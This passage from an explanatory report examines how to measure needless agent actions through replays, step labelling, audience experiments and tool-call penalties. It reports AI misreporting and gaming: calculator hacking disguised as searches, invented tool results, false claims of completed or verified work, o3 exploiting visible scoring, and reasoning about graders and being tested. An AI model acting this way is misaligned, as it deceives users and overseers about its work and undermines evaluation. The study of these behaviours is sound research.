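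Substitution shows whether the agent used a result, not whether the result was useful. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the agents' environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but opened or used it in only 37 to 50 per cent. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution in 97.5 per cent of runs but called the command in only 0.5 per cent. Hiding that documentation would hardly have changed the agent's behaviour, even though the documentation was highly informative.

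The method can also count a needless action as informative. An agent that sees "No information found" where it expected test output may run the test again. Its next action then changes because the output is missing, whether or not the result mattered. Replacing a pass with a realistic failure avoids this problem and comes closer to measuring whether a different result would have changed what the agent did.

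### Replaying the run with and without the action

An evaluator can measure an action's effect on success directly through replay, which means restoring the environment to its state just before the action and letting the agent continue many times. The agent takes the action in one group of continuations but not in the other, and the difference in success rates is the action's effect. The evaluator has to keep blocking the action in the second group, because an agent that habitually tests its patches will otherwise run the same test one step later.

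In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) replay failed runs to find the mistakes that caused the failures. Their environment simulates the back office of an online shop. Before each experiment, they repeat every earlier action and check that the output matches the original byte for byte. They then replace one action and let the same agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also replay the agent's original action five times and subtract its success rate from the new action's. Without this control, the new action would get credit for runs that would have succeeded anyway on a second try.

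The placebo also prevents irrelevant steps from being mistaken for causes of failure. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that redoing an early step gives the agent a new chance at every later step. If a run failed because of an unlucky choice at step 20, restarting it from step 3 will often lead to a better choice at step 20. Step 3 then appears to matter in a comparison with the recorded run, even if it was irrelevant. Comparing two groups that both restart from step 3 removes this effect.

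Some methods compare success before and after an action rather than with and without it. *PRInTS* (2025), which trains a model to score the steps of search agents, defines a step's information gain as the agent's average accuracy when it finishes the task from after the step, minus its average accuracy from before the step. This can hide the value of a habitual check. Suppose an agent's patches are right 90 per cent of the time, and it always tests them and repairs the wrong ones. Its chance of success is 100 per cent both before the test, because the test is still to come, and after it. The measured gain is zero, even though the agent would succeed only 90 per cent of the time without the test. He and colleagues avoid this problem by checking how much the agent's next action varies between replays. If it hardly varies, they substitute a different action and actually execute it.

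The largest of these replay experiments, *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026), deleted one document at a time from what a search agent with 7 billion parameters had read, then reran the rest of the search. One question was which party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. An early document named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It could not answer the question on its own, but it gave the agent the name to search for next.

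Across 23,322 deletions, 35.7 per cent of the documents appeared to help the agent even though they did not improve an answer when read alone. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that about a third of what the agent read was important in this way. That figure is probably too high. The median effect was zero, and on average the final answers were slightly better after a deletion. Each deletion had only one rerun and no placebo, and any small change to the text can change the course of a search. Many of the apparent benefits may therefore be due to chance, and about as many apparent harms balanced them. The Hawaii example shows that such documents exist, but the experiment doesn't establish how common they are.

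### Why a good check that passed can look useless

Suppose the agent's booking patch is correct, and the evaluator replays the run a thousand times from just before the first test. In one group of replays, the test passes and the agent submits the patch. In the other, the agent submits the same patch untested. Both groups succeed every time, so the test appears to have no effect. More replays won't help, because every replay starts with the same correct patch. Hiding the test result from the agent has the same weakness, because it makes no difference if the agent would have submitted the patch anyway.

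But the agent did not know that its patch was correct. To give the test proper credit, the evaluator has to average over the situations that the agent could not tell apart:

gain = Σ_r P(r) × [success with the action − success without it, when the result is r]

P(r) is the probability of result r given what the agent knew beforehand. For the first test of the booking patch, the gain is 0.9 × (1 − 1) + 0.1 × (1 − 0), or 10 percentage points. If the test is deterministic and has passed, a repeat has zero probability of failing, so repeating it gains nothing. The gain is the value of information, measured in success rates, before subtracting the resources the action uses.

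The evaluator can run the comparison on many tasks where the agent has reached a similar point, some with correct patches and some with faulty ones. It can also plant a real fault in a correct patch so that the test actually fails, then weight that case by how often such faults occur. Writing a false failure message is easier, but it may lead the agent to look for a bug that doesn't exist. He et al. never invent tool output, because changing a result measures something different from changing an action.

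An evaluator has to group test runs by what the agent already knew before each run. If all the runs go into one group, repeат runs will get part of the credit that belongs to the first runs. Grouping runs by how the test turned out is equally misleading.

Averaging also fixes the substitution score. Kong and colleagues prove that the score's average over possible results equals the mutual information between the result and the next action, a standard measure of how much one depends on the other. If the agent submits after a pass and repairs after a failure, the mutual information for the first test is 0.47 bits, the same as the average surprise. The proof compares each action with the agent's average behaviour over all possible results, but the practical method uses a fixed placeholder instead, so real scores only approximate the mutual information. Mutual information also doesn't reflect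 the stakes, since it is 0.47 bits whether a wrong patch wastes 100 minutes or 10,000.

*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) makes a related distinction between the expected and the realised reduction in uncertainty. The expected reduction is never negative for a reasoner that updates its beliefs consistently, but an individual result can still increase uncertainty. For example, the flaky test always fails wrong patches and also fails a fifth of correct ones, so one failure raises the chance that the patch is wrong from 10 to about 36 per cent. The agent's uncertainty doubles from 0.47 to 0.94 bits. A training score based on the realised change would penalise the agent for running the test, even though the result gave it good reason to recheck the patch.

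### How many replays are enough?

With *n* runs in each group and success rates of p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Suppose an agent succeeds in 62 of 100 replays with an action and in 60 of 100 without it. The standard error of this 2-point difference is √(0.4756 / 100), or about 7 percentage points, so the action could plausibly have raised the success rate by 15 points or lowered it by 11. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 0.4756 / 0.01², or about 4,800 replays in each group.

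With 4,800 replays per group, an evaluation would detect a true 2-point effect only about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it requires about 9,300 replays per group. In the developer sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median step cost 7 cents. At that price, judging one action with two groups of 4,800 replays, each 30 steps long, would cost about $20,000.

Showing that an action is needless can take still more runs, because the evaluator has to rule out any gain large enough to justify the time the action takes. The test of the booking patch takes 1 minute and can save 90, so it is worthwhile if it raises the success rate by just 1.1 points. A standard error of 1 point is too large to rule out a gain that small.

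Actual studies use far fewer replays. He and colleagues ran eight continuations from each of 190 points in runs where an agent had to find the files responsible for a bug. The 1,901 continuations took 12.7 hours. Of the 190 estimated effects, 5.3 per cent were statistically significant before correction for multiple tests, which is about what chance would produce, and none was afterwards. This does not mean that the steps were useless. With a yes-or-no outcome and success rates near 60 per cent, eight runs per group give a standard error of about 24 points. (The study scored the share of correct files found, so its precision differed somewhat.)

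A few replays can be enough to find a decisive mistake. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failed runs in which the agent rarely recovered on its own, and the best model's replacement actions raised the success rate by 51.3 points. But even in these favourable conditions, none of the 78 pairwise differences among the 13 models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Training methods can tolerate more noise because errors partly cancel over many updates. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding run in which the agent read a test file at its third turn and later succeeded. In an alternative continuation, it read the documentation instead and failed. The training method attributed the whole difference in outcome to the choice of file, but the paper cautions that a single pair of continuations doesn't establish what one action contributed.

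It is usually better to spread replays over many tasks than to concentrate them on one action. A few thousand pairs of runs, each from a different task, can show whether a type of check is worthwhile on average. They also include cases where the check fails, which replays of one correct patch cannot. Using the same tasks in both groups reduces noise, since a task that the agent always solves or always fails adds no noise.

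### Can people or AI graders label the steps instead?

Labelling steps takes far fewer resources than replaying them. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 trajectories as helpful, neutral or harmful. Two experts labelled each step independently and agreed on 89.1 per cent of them, with a kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, of 0.767. The experts could see labels from three AI models, which may have raised their agreement. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without seeing the AI labels and matched the original labels on 84.1 per cent of steps.

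The best of the 20 AI graders matched the human labels on 81.6 per cent of steps, but this figure is a poor measure of how well it recognises needless actions. Neutral steps made up at most about 10 per cent of any group of trajectories, so a grader could misjudge all of them and still score well. The two graders examined most closely had the most trouble with neutral steps and often labelled them helpful. The neutral label is also broader than "needless", since it includes reasonable exploration and failures outside the agent's control.

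People also have difficulty identifying needless steps. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of graders for agents that operate a computer, reports that redundant actions were considerably harder to identify reliably than incorrect ones, so it concentrates on steps that were critical to success or failure.

There is little evidence on whether information-gain and replay scores agree with human labels. Canale and Soulis use no labels, partly because several corrections may rescue the same run. They also cite an analysis of existing benchmarks in which always blaming the last step matched the labels 67 to 96 per cent of the time. He et al. note that annotators may consistently call a step defective even though it has no measurable effect on the outcome. High agreement would therefore show that a score predicts people's judgements, but not that it measures what an action contributed.

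Hindsight can also skew an AI grader's judgment. He et al. asked a grader to pick the step most responsible for a run's outcome, first with the steps after each candidate hidden and then with the whole run visible. The second time, the grader chose a later step than it had the first time in 59 of 70 cases, and on average its choice moved by more than half the length of the run. Two other graders showed the same tendency.

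Later steps sometimes show what an action was for. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) describes an agent that opened a microwave to heat a mug. A grader that saw only the immediate result gave the action a progress score of 0.18. The score rose to 0.66 when the grader could also see the agent heat the mug, and to 0.76 when it could see the complete run. When an action gathers information, however, the rest of the run shows only what followed from the result the agent got, not what would have followed from a different result.

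A grader's instructions can make it judge steps in hindsight. *CRISP* (2026) has an AI grader work backwards from the final answer and keep only the steps that supply necessary evidence. If one step gave a weak clue and another supplied the necessary evidence, the grader marks the first as non-critical. This is a sensible way to shorten a finished search, but it also counts a reasonable search that found nothing useful as waste.

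A grader judging whether an action was worth choosing should see only the history up to that point, as in *Agent-Editing World Model*. The grader can then list the possible results and say whether any should change the agent's next step. The evaluator can test the grader on cases built to have a known answer, such as the door task, where the register already named the working key. Matching cases where the register is outdated, so checking is useful, would reveal a grader that calls every check needless.

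### Five tests of one repeated test run

Suppose the agent's booking patch has passed its test once, and the agent now runs the same test again. The table compares this repeat with the first run. The first two columns assume a deterministic test that catches every wrong patch, and the third assumes the flaky test that misses a wrong patch 30 per cent of the time. The agent submits after a pass and repairs the patch correctly after a failure.

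| Test | First run | Repeat, deterministic | Repeat, flaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same command, unchanged state? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Success without the run | 90% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Average surprise | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0.16 bits |
| Chance that the result changes the next action | 10% | 0 | 2.3% |
| Gain in success, replaying one correct patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain in success, averaged over patches | 10 points | 0 | 2.3 points |

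Every test classifies the deterministic repeat as needless. The flaky repeat is harder to classify, because it looks needless when judged by exact repetition, by the agent's high success rate without it, or by replays of one correct patch. The averaged tests show it has a small effect, which is enough to justify the run at the costs given earlier.

### A scoring sheet

An evaluation should report success, needless actions and missed necessary checks as separate figures. Evaluators can measure missed checks most reliably if they decide in advance which checks a task requires. *From Evidence to Action* does this for 656 cases. Each case lists the facts the agent must establish before it takes a consequential step, such as issuing a refund, and a program looks for them in the record of tool calls. The evidence has to concern the right object. If the agent reads that one charge was $49.99, it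 has not established the amount of another charge, even if the two are equal. The best of ten combinations of model and harness passed 67.2 per cent of the cases.

| Figure | What to count | How to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Tasks completed correctly | A check of the final state that the agent cannot see |
| Needless actions | Actions that could neither inform the agent nor advance the task | Exact repeats on a verified unchanged state, and cases that are needless by construction |
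| Missed necessary checks | Required facts not established before a consequential step | A list written before the run, compared with the tool calls |
| Unresolved actions | Actions that may or may not have been worthwhile | Averaged replays for each type of action, where the budget allows |

The last line is there so that evaluators don't count every unproductive search as waste. It will often be the longest, because most actions are neither exact repeats nor listed as required checks.

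A hypothetical example with three agents shows why the figures should stay separate. Each agent writes 100 patches for the booking site, and 10 of them are wrong. The first agent never tests, the second runs the deterministic test once on each patch, and the third runs it three times on each patch before acting on the result. The costs are the same as before.

| Agent | Correct patches submitted | Needless test runs | Necessary tests missed | Minutes lost |
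|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tests | 90 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Tests once | 100 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Tests three times | 100 | 200 | 0 | 400 |

Ranking agents only by how few needless actions they take puts the agent that never tests in a tie for first place, even though it loses two and a half times as many minutes as the agent that runs every test three times.

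## How can one test whether an action is done for an audience?

The most direct test is to keep the task the same, change what the agent believes about who will see its steps, and compare how many needless actions it takes. No one appears to have published such an experiment. It would be difficult to run because models often recognise tests and may not write down their real reason for an action. The best-documented similar behaviour is calculator hacking, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its browser for arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web, but OpenAI's reports don't establish why training produced it.

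### Why proof of waste is not enough

Suppose the agent on the booking site needlessly repeats a deterministic test. The record would look the same whether the agent had lost track of the earlier result, acted out of habit or repeated the test to impress a reviewer. Collecting more such records doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because all three predict them.

Changing whether an agent expects an audience can help show whether it repeats actions out of forgetfulness or to look careful. A forgetful agent would repeat actions just as often when nobody is reading, but an agent that wants credit for looking careful gains nothing from a repeat that nobody will see. If needless actions become more common when the agent expects a grader to judge its steps as well as its result, that would suggest it takes them for the audience. Greenblatt's account of apparent-success-seeking would predict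 such an increase.

### An experiment with two audiences

Researchers could give an agent a set of programming tasks like the leap-year bug, with the same code, tools and tests in every run. Only one sentence in the instructions would differ:

- *Steps visible:* a grader will read the full record of the work and the final patch.
- *Result only:* a grader will read the final patch and nothing else.

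Both versions mention a grader, since otherwise a difference in behavior might arise only because the agent expects to be graded in one version and not the other. Both should also state that the grader will rerun the tests. Otherwise the agent might have a good reason to repeat a test when its steps are visible, because a new passing result at the end of the log saves the reader from searching for the earlier one.

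Researchers should count only actions that are certain to be needless, such as rerunning a deterministic test on unchanged code while the earlier result is still in the agent's context. An agent that expects scrutiny may also run a useful test it would otherwise have skipped, and counting every test would confuse that improvement with acting for show.

Suppose the agent makes at least one needless check in 60 of 200 runs (30 per cent) when its steps are visible, and in 40 of 200 (20 per cent) when only the result is. The standard error of the difference is

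√[(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 200] ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for the 10-point difference runs from about 1.6 to 18.4 points. If the audience made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The audience probably matters in this example, but the effect could be tiny or almost twice as large as it looks. It would also explain at most about a third of the runs with needless checks, since the agent makes them in 20 per cent of runs even when it expects nobody to see them.

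Two hundred runs per group is slightly too few to reliably detect a true difference of 10 points. An experiment of this size would detect it about 64 per cent of the time, and raising that to 80 per cent takes about 290 runs per group. These figures hold only if the runs are independent, so the runs should cover many tasks instead of repeating a few.

An agent told that somebody will read its steps might also infer that the job is important and double-check out of misplaced caution. To test for this, the researchers can add runs that raise the stakes without changing who sees the steps, for example by stating that the site goes live in an hour. If needless checks rise just as much in those runs, the agent is more likely being cautious than performing for a reader.

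An agent told that a grader will read its steps may also take this as a request for thoroughness, and follow it as it would any other instruction. Varying the grader's stated preference separates this compliance from acting for an audience. In half of the runs with each audience, the instructions state that the grader likes thorough work, and in the other half that the grader dislikes wasted steps. The table gives invented rates of needless checks, in per cent, that would fit each explanation.

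| Explanation | Steps visible, likes thoroughness | Steps visible, dislikes waste | Result only, likes thoroughness | Result only, dislikes waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit or forgetting | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Compliance with the grader's taste | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Performance for the grader | 30 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

An obedient agent avoids waste if the grader dislikes it, even when the grader will never know, while a performing agent adapts to the grader's taste only where the grader can see. In the last row, the grader's taste would have an effect 15 points larger when the steps are visible. With 200 runs in each of the four conditions, the standard error of that difference would be about 5.7 points, so the experiment is feasible.

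### Changing what the grader sees in training

Even if the audience made no difference in such an experiment, the agent's checks might still be for show. If training reinforced the checks because they looked careful, the habit can persist when nobody is reading. To detect this, researchers have to vary the grader during training.

Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with an AI grader that sees the full trajectory of one copy and only the result of the other. Both copies would then do new tasks under identical instructions that do not mention a grader. If the copy graded on its full trajectory makes more needless checks, then letting the grader see the steps during training caused the difference.

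That still doesn't prove that the grader rewarded the needless checks. A grader that reads everything may reward useful tests, and an agent that tests more may also repeat itself more. In a stricter version, the grader reads the trajectory in both cases, but in one case a program first deletes the exact repeats, so the only difference is whether the grader can see them. If the agent learns to repeat tests more often when the repeats are visible, training reinforced them because the grader saw them. A grader that penalizes repeats as waste would lower the rate instead.

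Each condition would need several training runs, because a model can pick up a habit by chance. If the rate of needless checks has a standard deviation of 5 points across otherwise identical training runs, the difference between two models, one from each condition, has a standard error of about 7 points, however many times researchers test each model. With four training runs per condition, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points.

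The researchers could also give each trained model both sets of instructions from the first experiment to test whether it acts only out of habit or deliberately performs for an audience.

### The closest published experiments

Published experiments come close to this design but don't measure needless actions. In a March 2026 post on models that reason about graders, OpenAI describes a question-answering test in which the model learns that it is being evaluated. In one version, scoring above a threshold will block the model's deployment, and in the other, scoring below the same threshold will. As training went on, the model reasoned more about being evaluated, but only in the version that gave it a reason to underperform. The comparison isolates an incentive, as an audience experiment should, but it measures only what the model wrote.

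METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set where it could read the entire scoring function. Seeing how the score works may have encouraged the cheating. But METR points out that the second set used different software around the model and may also have been harder, so the comparison can't show how much the visible scoring contributed.

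There is some direct evidence that a current model responds to an observer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that just telling the model its reasoning is monitored can make it shorten that reasoning disproportionately. This doesn't tell us whether the model would also add or drop test runs.

### Calculator hacking

Suppose a user asks how much a 4 per cent increase adds to a monthly rent of £1,250. The model types the calculation into its browser tool, gets £50, and responds as if it had looked something up. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this calculator hacking, and it first appeared with GPT-5.1.

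One study used a method called deployment simulation to test whether OpenAI could have found this behaviour before release. The new model writes the next reply in conversations that users had with an older model, each cut off after a user's message. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed, and AI graders count the known kinds. After release, the same graders count the known kinds in real conversations to check how accurately the simulation forecast them. The forecasts used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, so they cover chat and not long coding runs. A separate experiment replayed about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees, with another model imitating the tools' responses.

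Williams and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.1 in retrospect and found that the audit would have exposed calculator hacking before release. Ordinary requests were enough to bring out the behaviour, although no existing test covered it. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the same research, reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. That made it an easy case, and the audit might have missed a rarer behaviour.

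The method did badly at predicting how often GPT-5.4 would do it. The table gives rates per 100,000 turns for calculator hacking and three related behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
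| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast, though still rare at about one turn in 2,800. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a closer estimate. Williams and colleagues finalized the forecast after the model's release but before looking at the data they would check it against. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. They suspect the software they used to generate the replies, and have since changed it. The forecast for misstated and invented tool results was nearly right, so the problem did not affect all tool-related behaviour equally.

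The error matters because OpenAI was already using such forecasts to judge new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) concluded from an earlier simulation that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely, but calculator hacking then more than tripled. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reported no calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is encouraging, but given the earlier error, only a count in real conversations could show that the behaviour has gone.

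The table also shows that GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results about six times as often as it passed off arithmetic as a search (calculator hacking), so outright false reports were a much bigger problem in ChatGPT.

### Is calculator hacking an action for show?

By definition, the model behaves as if it had searched when it had not. It is less clear that the browser call itself was for show. If the user needed the calculation and the model couldn't do it reliably alone, the call was useful and the model only misrepresented it. If the calculation was trivial, the call was unnecessary. The published rates don't separate these cases.

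The cause is uncertain too. OpenAI calls the behaviour a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a flaw in how training scores it. But neither that account nor the paper by Williams and colleagues explains what the flaw was, or whether a grader mistook the calculation for a search. The GPT-5.4 system card lists it as a deceptive behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a label that suggests the model was saving itself work, because a real search would have produced sources to cite.

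Calculator hacking is a strong candidate for an action done for show, but it is not a confirmed case. Whether it qualifies depends on what training rewarded. If runs scored higher because they seemed to include a search, the browser calls were for show, even if no person was ever fooled. They were not for show if training rewarded some other effect of the calls and the pretence was a by-product. An audience experiment could provide more evidence by telling the model in some runs that the user will see a list of its browser calls, and in others that the user will see only its answer. If the model makes fewer of these calls when the list is hidden, it is probably making some of them so that the user will see them.

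### When the agent recognises the test

An audience experiment works only if the agent believes what the instructions say about the audience. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The copy classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each type of standard test as evaluations, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.12 per cent of simulated ones. The standard tests included SWE-bench and AIME problems, which also supply much of the evidence on needless tests and tool calls. The copy seemed to identify them by obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

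These figures measure what the model can recognise when asked, but the agent may not think about it while working. If it does, it may not believe that only its result will count. Suppose that half of the result-only runs in the earlier example behave as if somebody were reading the steps. Their rate of needless checks would rise from 20 to 25 per cent, and the difference between the groups would shrink from 10 points to 5. Detecting this smaller difference 80 per cent of the time would take about 1,250 runs per group instead of 290.

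Researchers could make the experiment less obvious to the agent by running it on replayed conversations and describing an ordinary product setting. They could tell the agent that the app shows the user either every step or only the final answer, without mentioning a grader.

Newer models may recognise replayed tasks as tests more often than GPT-5.2 did. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. In separate tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra voiced such awareness in 41.1 to 50.6 per cent of samples, depending on how long it was set to think. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

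### Reasoning about graders

OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored, rather than about the task itself. Williams and colleagues found it in 0.12 per cent of GPT-5.2's real conversations, but in 29 per cent of its SWE-bench runs and 76 per cent of runs on tests designed to tempt it into reward hacking. An agent that thinks about graders more often has more opportunity to deliberately perform for them, so benchmarks could exaggerate how often agents act for show in real use.

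This kind of reasoning can grow during training. OpenAI studied part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and found that metagaming increased on tests of both ability and alignment. On at least one test it rose while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The model also began to search its environment for a grader that it assumed was there. This search doesn't help the user, but the model may be trying to find out how to score well rather than to look diligent.

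In one case, a model was told not to use code for its calculations. In its written reasoning, it considered breaking the rule, then noted that a monitor would see the calls: "they will know because I'm executing code via functions". It decided to obey. This reasoning links a choice about a tool call to an expected observer. An audience experiment tests for the same link, although here it led the model to avoid an action instead of adding one.

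A model can also think about a grader without acting any differently. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI therefore separately counts "oversight gaming", where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation is meant to show. Another model identifies these cases by reading the reasoning, but OpenAI warns that this method cannot establish what caused the behaviour. The most reliable test is to change the audience and see whether the behaviour changes.

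### Why the agent's own reasons are not enough

If an agent's reasoning mentions impressing a reviewer, that is useful evidence that it acted for an audience. For example, a monitor of OpenAI's internal traffic flagged a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. But the absence of such a remark proves little, because models can be influenced by things their reasoning doesn't acknowledge.

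OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes a test with health questions, some of which include the patient's own diagnosis. The model was more likely to choose a diagnosis when the patient had suggested it. But in the cases that OpenAI examined, the model's reasoning was cautious about the patient's opinion, often raised the possibility that it was a trap, and did not visibly cite it as evidence. GPT-6 Astra likewise gave reasons that looked independent of the patient's opinion. Only a comparison across many answers revealed the influence. An audience might similarly lead an agent to run needless checks without its reasoning showing this.

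Training may also change what a model writes about graders without changing what it responds to. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has to log values that exceed a limit and could falsify the log instead. Between a late stage of o3's reinforcement learning and its release, written metagaming (reasoning about graders or oversight) on this test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

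Asking the agent afterwards is even less reliable. In the door task, the agent never mentioned the order of the tools in its explanations, although Yin had shown that the order mattered. An agent asked why it repeated a test can always cite caution, which sounds reasonable whether the real cause was caution, habit or a grader. Its answer may suggest what to vary in the next experiment, but the experiment is still necessary.

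## How can needless actions be reduced without losing useful checks?

Training can remove many needless tool calls with little loss of average accuracy, as long as it penalizes calls mainly on tasks the agent can already solve. If the penalty is too large, or starts before the agent can use its tools well, the agent may stop using them altogether. Reminders during a run often change what an agent does, but in a test of 1,350 runs they did not clearly help it finish more tasks. Changes to grading could remove the incentive to look busy, though nobody appears to have tested whether they reduce needless actions. Most experiments report only total calls and accuracy, so a drop in accuracy is usually the only sign that an agent has stopped making calls it needed.

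### Setting a price for each call

An agent could be given a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 for each tool call. A check that takes one tool call and raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points would add 0.10 to the average reward before the 0.05 penalty, so training would encourage it. If the check raised the chance by only 2 points, it would add 0.02, which is less than the penalty, so training would discourage it.

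Developers can also apply an efficiency penalty only to successful runs, as Zeng and colleagues did in their reward. The agent is then penalized less often on hard tasks, because fewer of its runs succeed. The table gives the average reward for three checks under each rule.

| Success without the check | Success with it | Reward without it | Reward with it, every run pays | Reward with it, only successes pay |
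|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.855 |
| 90% | 92% | 0.900 | 0.870 | 0.874 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.114 |

The last check adds only 2 points, but it pays when failed runs are free, because the agent rarely has to pay for it.

A single penalty for every action doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. In the booking example, a test takes 1 minute and catching a wrong patch saves 90 minutes, so the right penalty is 1/90, or about 0.011. If a wrong patch would waste 10,000 minutes, the right penalty is about 0.0001, and a penalty of 0.05 is 500 times too high.

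This matters most for checks that rarely find anything. A test that catches a fault in one patch out of 200 raises success by half a percentage point, so a penalty of 0.05 trains the agent to drop it. Dropping it is sensible when a fault wastes 100 minutes, because the test takes a minute and saves only 0.45 minutes on average. When a fault wastes 10,000 minutes, the same test saves about 50 minutes on average. Training also provides few examples of the test's value, because there is only about an 8 per cent chance that it catches anything in a group of 16 attempts.

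### Why penalties can teach an agent to avoid its tools

Penalizing tool calls in every run does the most harm when the agent fails. Suppose four attempts at a hard task all fail, after 0, 2, 4 and 6 calls. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, their rewards are 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. GRPO, which compares attempts with one another, turns these into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The agent learns to give up immediately on hard tasks, where it may need its tools most. If the penalty applies only to successful runs, all four rewards are zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

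In *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) added a bonus for efficiency to the reward for a correct answer. The model then increased its reward by making fewer tool calls without getting the answer right.

Penalising searches early in training can also stop an agent from learning to search well. A search might eventually raise the success rate by 30 percentage points, but may add only 2 while the agent still writes poor queries. A penalty of 0.05 per call outweighs that small gain, so training makes searching rarer before the agent gets better at it. Once the agent searches in only 1 per cent of attempts, about six in seven groups of 16 attempts contain no search, which leaves few examples from which it could learn that searching helps.

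Penalizing tool calls only in successful runs reduces the risk that an agent will skip useful checks, but doesn't remove it. On easy tasks, the successful attempts with the fewest calls still get the highest rewards, and the agent can carry the habit of avoiding calls over to hard tasks.

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) report such a collapse. When they trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional efficiency reward, it drifted towards making no calls partway through training. This did not happen to a model of the same size trained with their own reward at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps.

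### Rewards that depend on efficiency

Wang and colleagues avoid rewarding failure by multiplying instead of adding. Their method, called OTC, gives a wrong answer 0 and a correct one a factor that shrinks as calls increase. In the simpler of its two versions, the factor for *m* calls is

cos( mπ / (2m + c) )

where *c* is the most calls the agent may make. With a limit of four searches, a correct answer earns 1 with no search, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.50 with four.

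The other version works with GRPO and adjusts the factor to each question. It records *n*, the fewest calls in any correct attempt so far. If *n* is at least 1, the factor for an attempt with *m* calls simplifies to sin(mπ / (m + n)), which is highest when the agent makes exactly *n* calls. If *n* is 0, the cosine formula applies. A single lucky guess without a search can therefore lower *n* to 0, and later attempts at that question are then judged against zero calls.

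The table compares OTC with training on correct answers alone, using Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Model and training algorithm | Searches per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 1.74 → 1.01 | 40.3% → 35.5% |
| 3B, GRPO | 1.43 → 1.01 | 40.4% → 44.4% |
| 7B, PPO | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9% → 44.6% |
| 7B, GRPO | 1.70 → 0.99 | 39.9% → 44.4% |

PPO is an older algorithm that does not compare groups of attempts. The third row is the most striking, with 68 per cent fewer searches and almost the same accuracy. But the smaller model lost nearly 5 points of accuracy with the same algorithm. Wang and colleagues also told the models in the prompt to search only when necessary, so the reward may not be the only cause of the reduction.

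Overall accuracy can stay stable even when a model skips searches it needed. In the third row, the OTC model got 6.5 per cent of the questions right where the other model got them wrong, and the reverse happened for 6.9 per cent. Some of these differences are ordinary variation between two trained models, and the totals don't show how many of the lost answers needed another search. The risk is clearer on 2Wiki, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. There, the 7B model trained with GRPO dropped from 2.52 searches per question to 0.94, and from 34.0 to 31.1 per cent accuracy.

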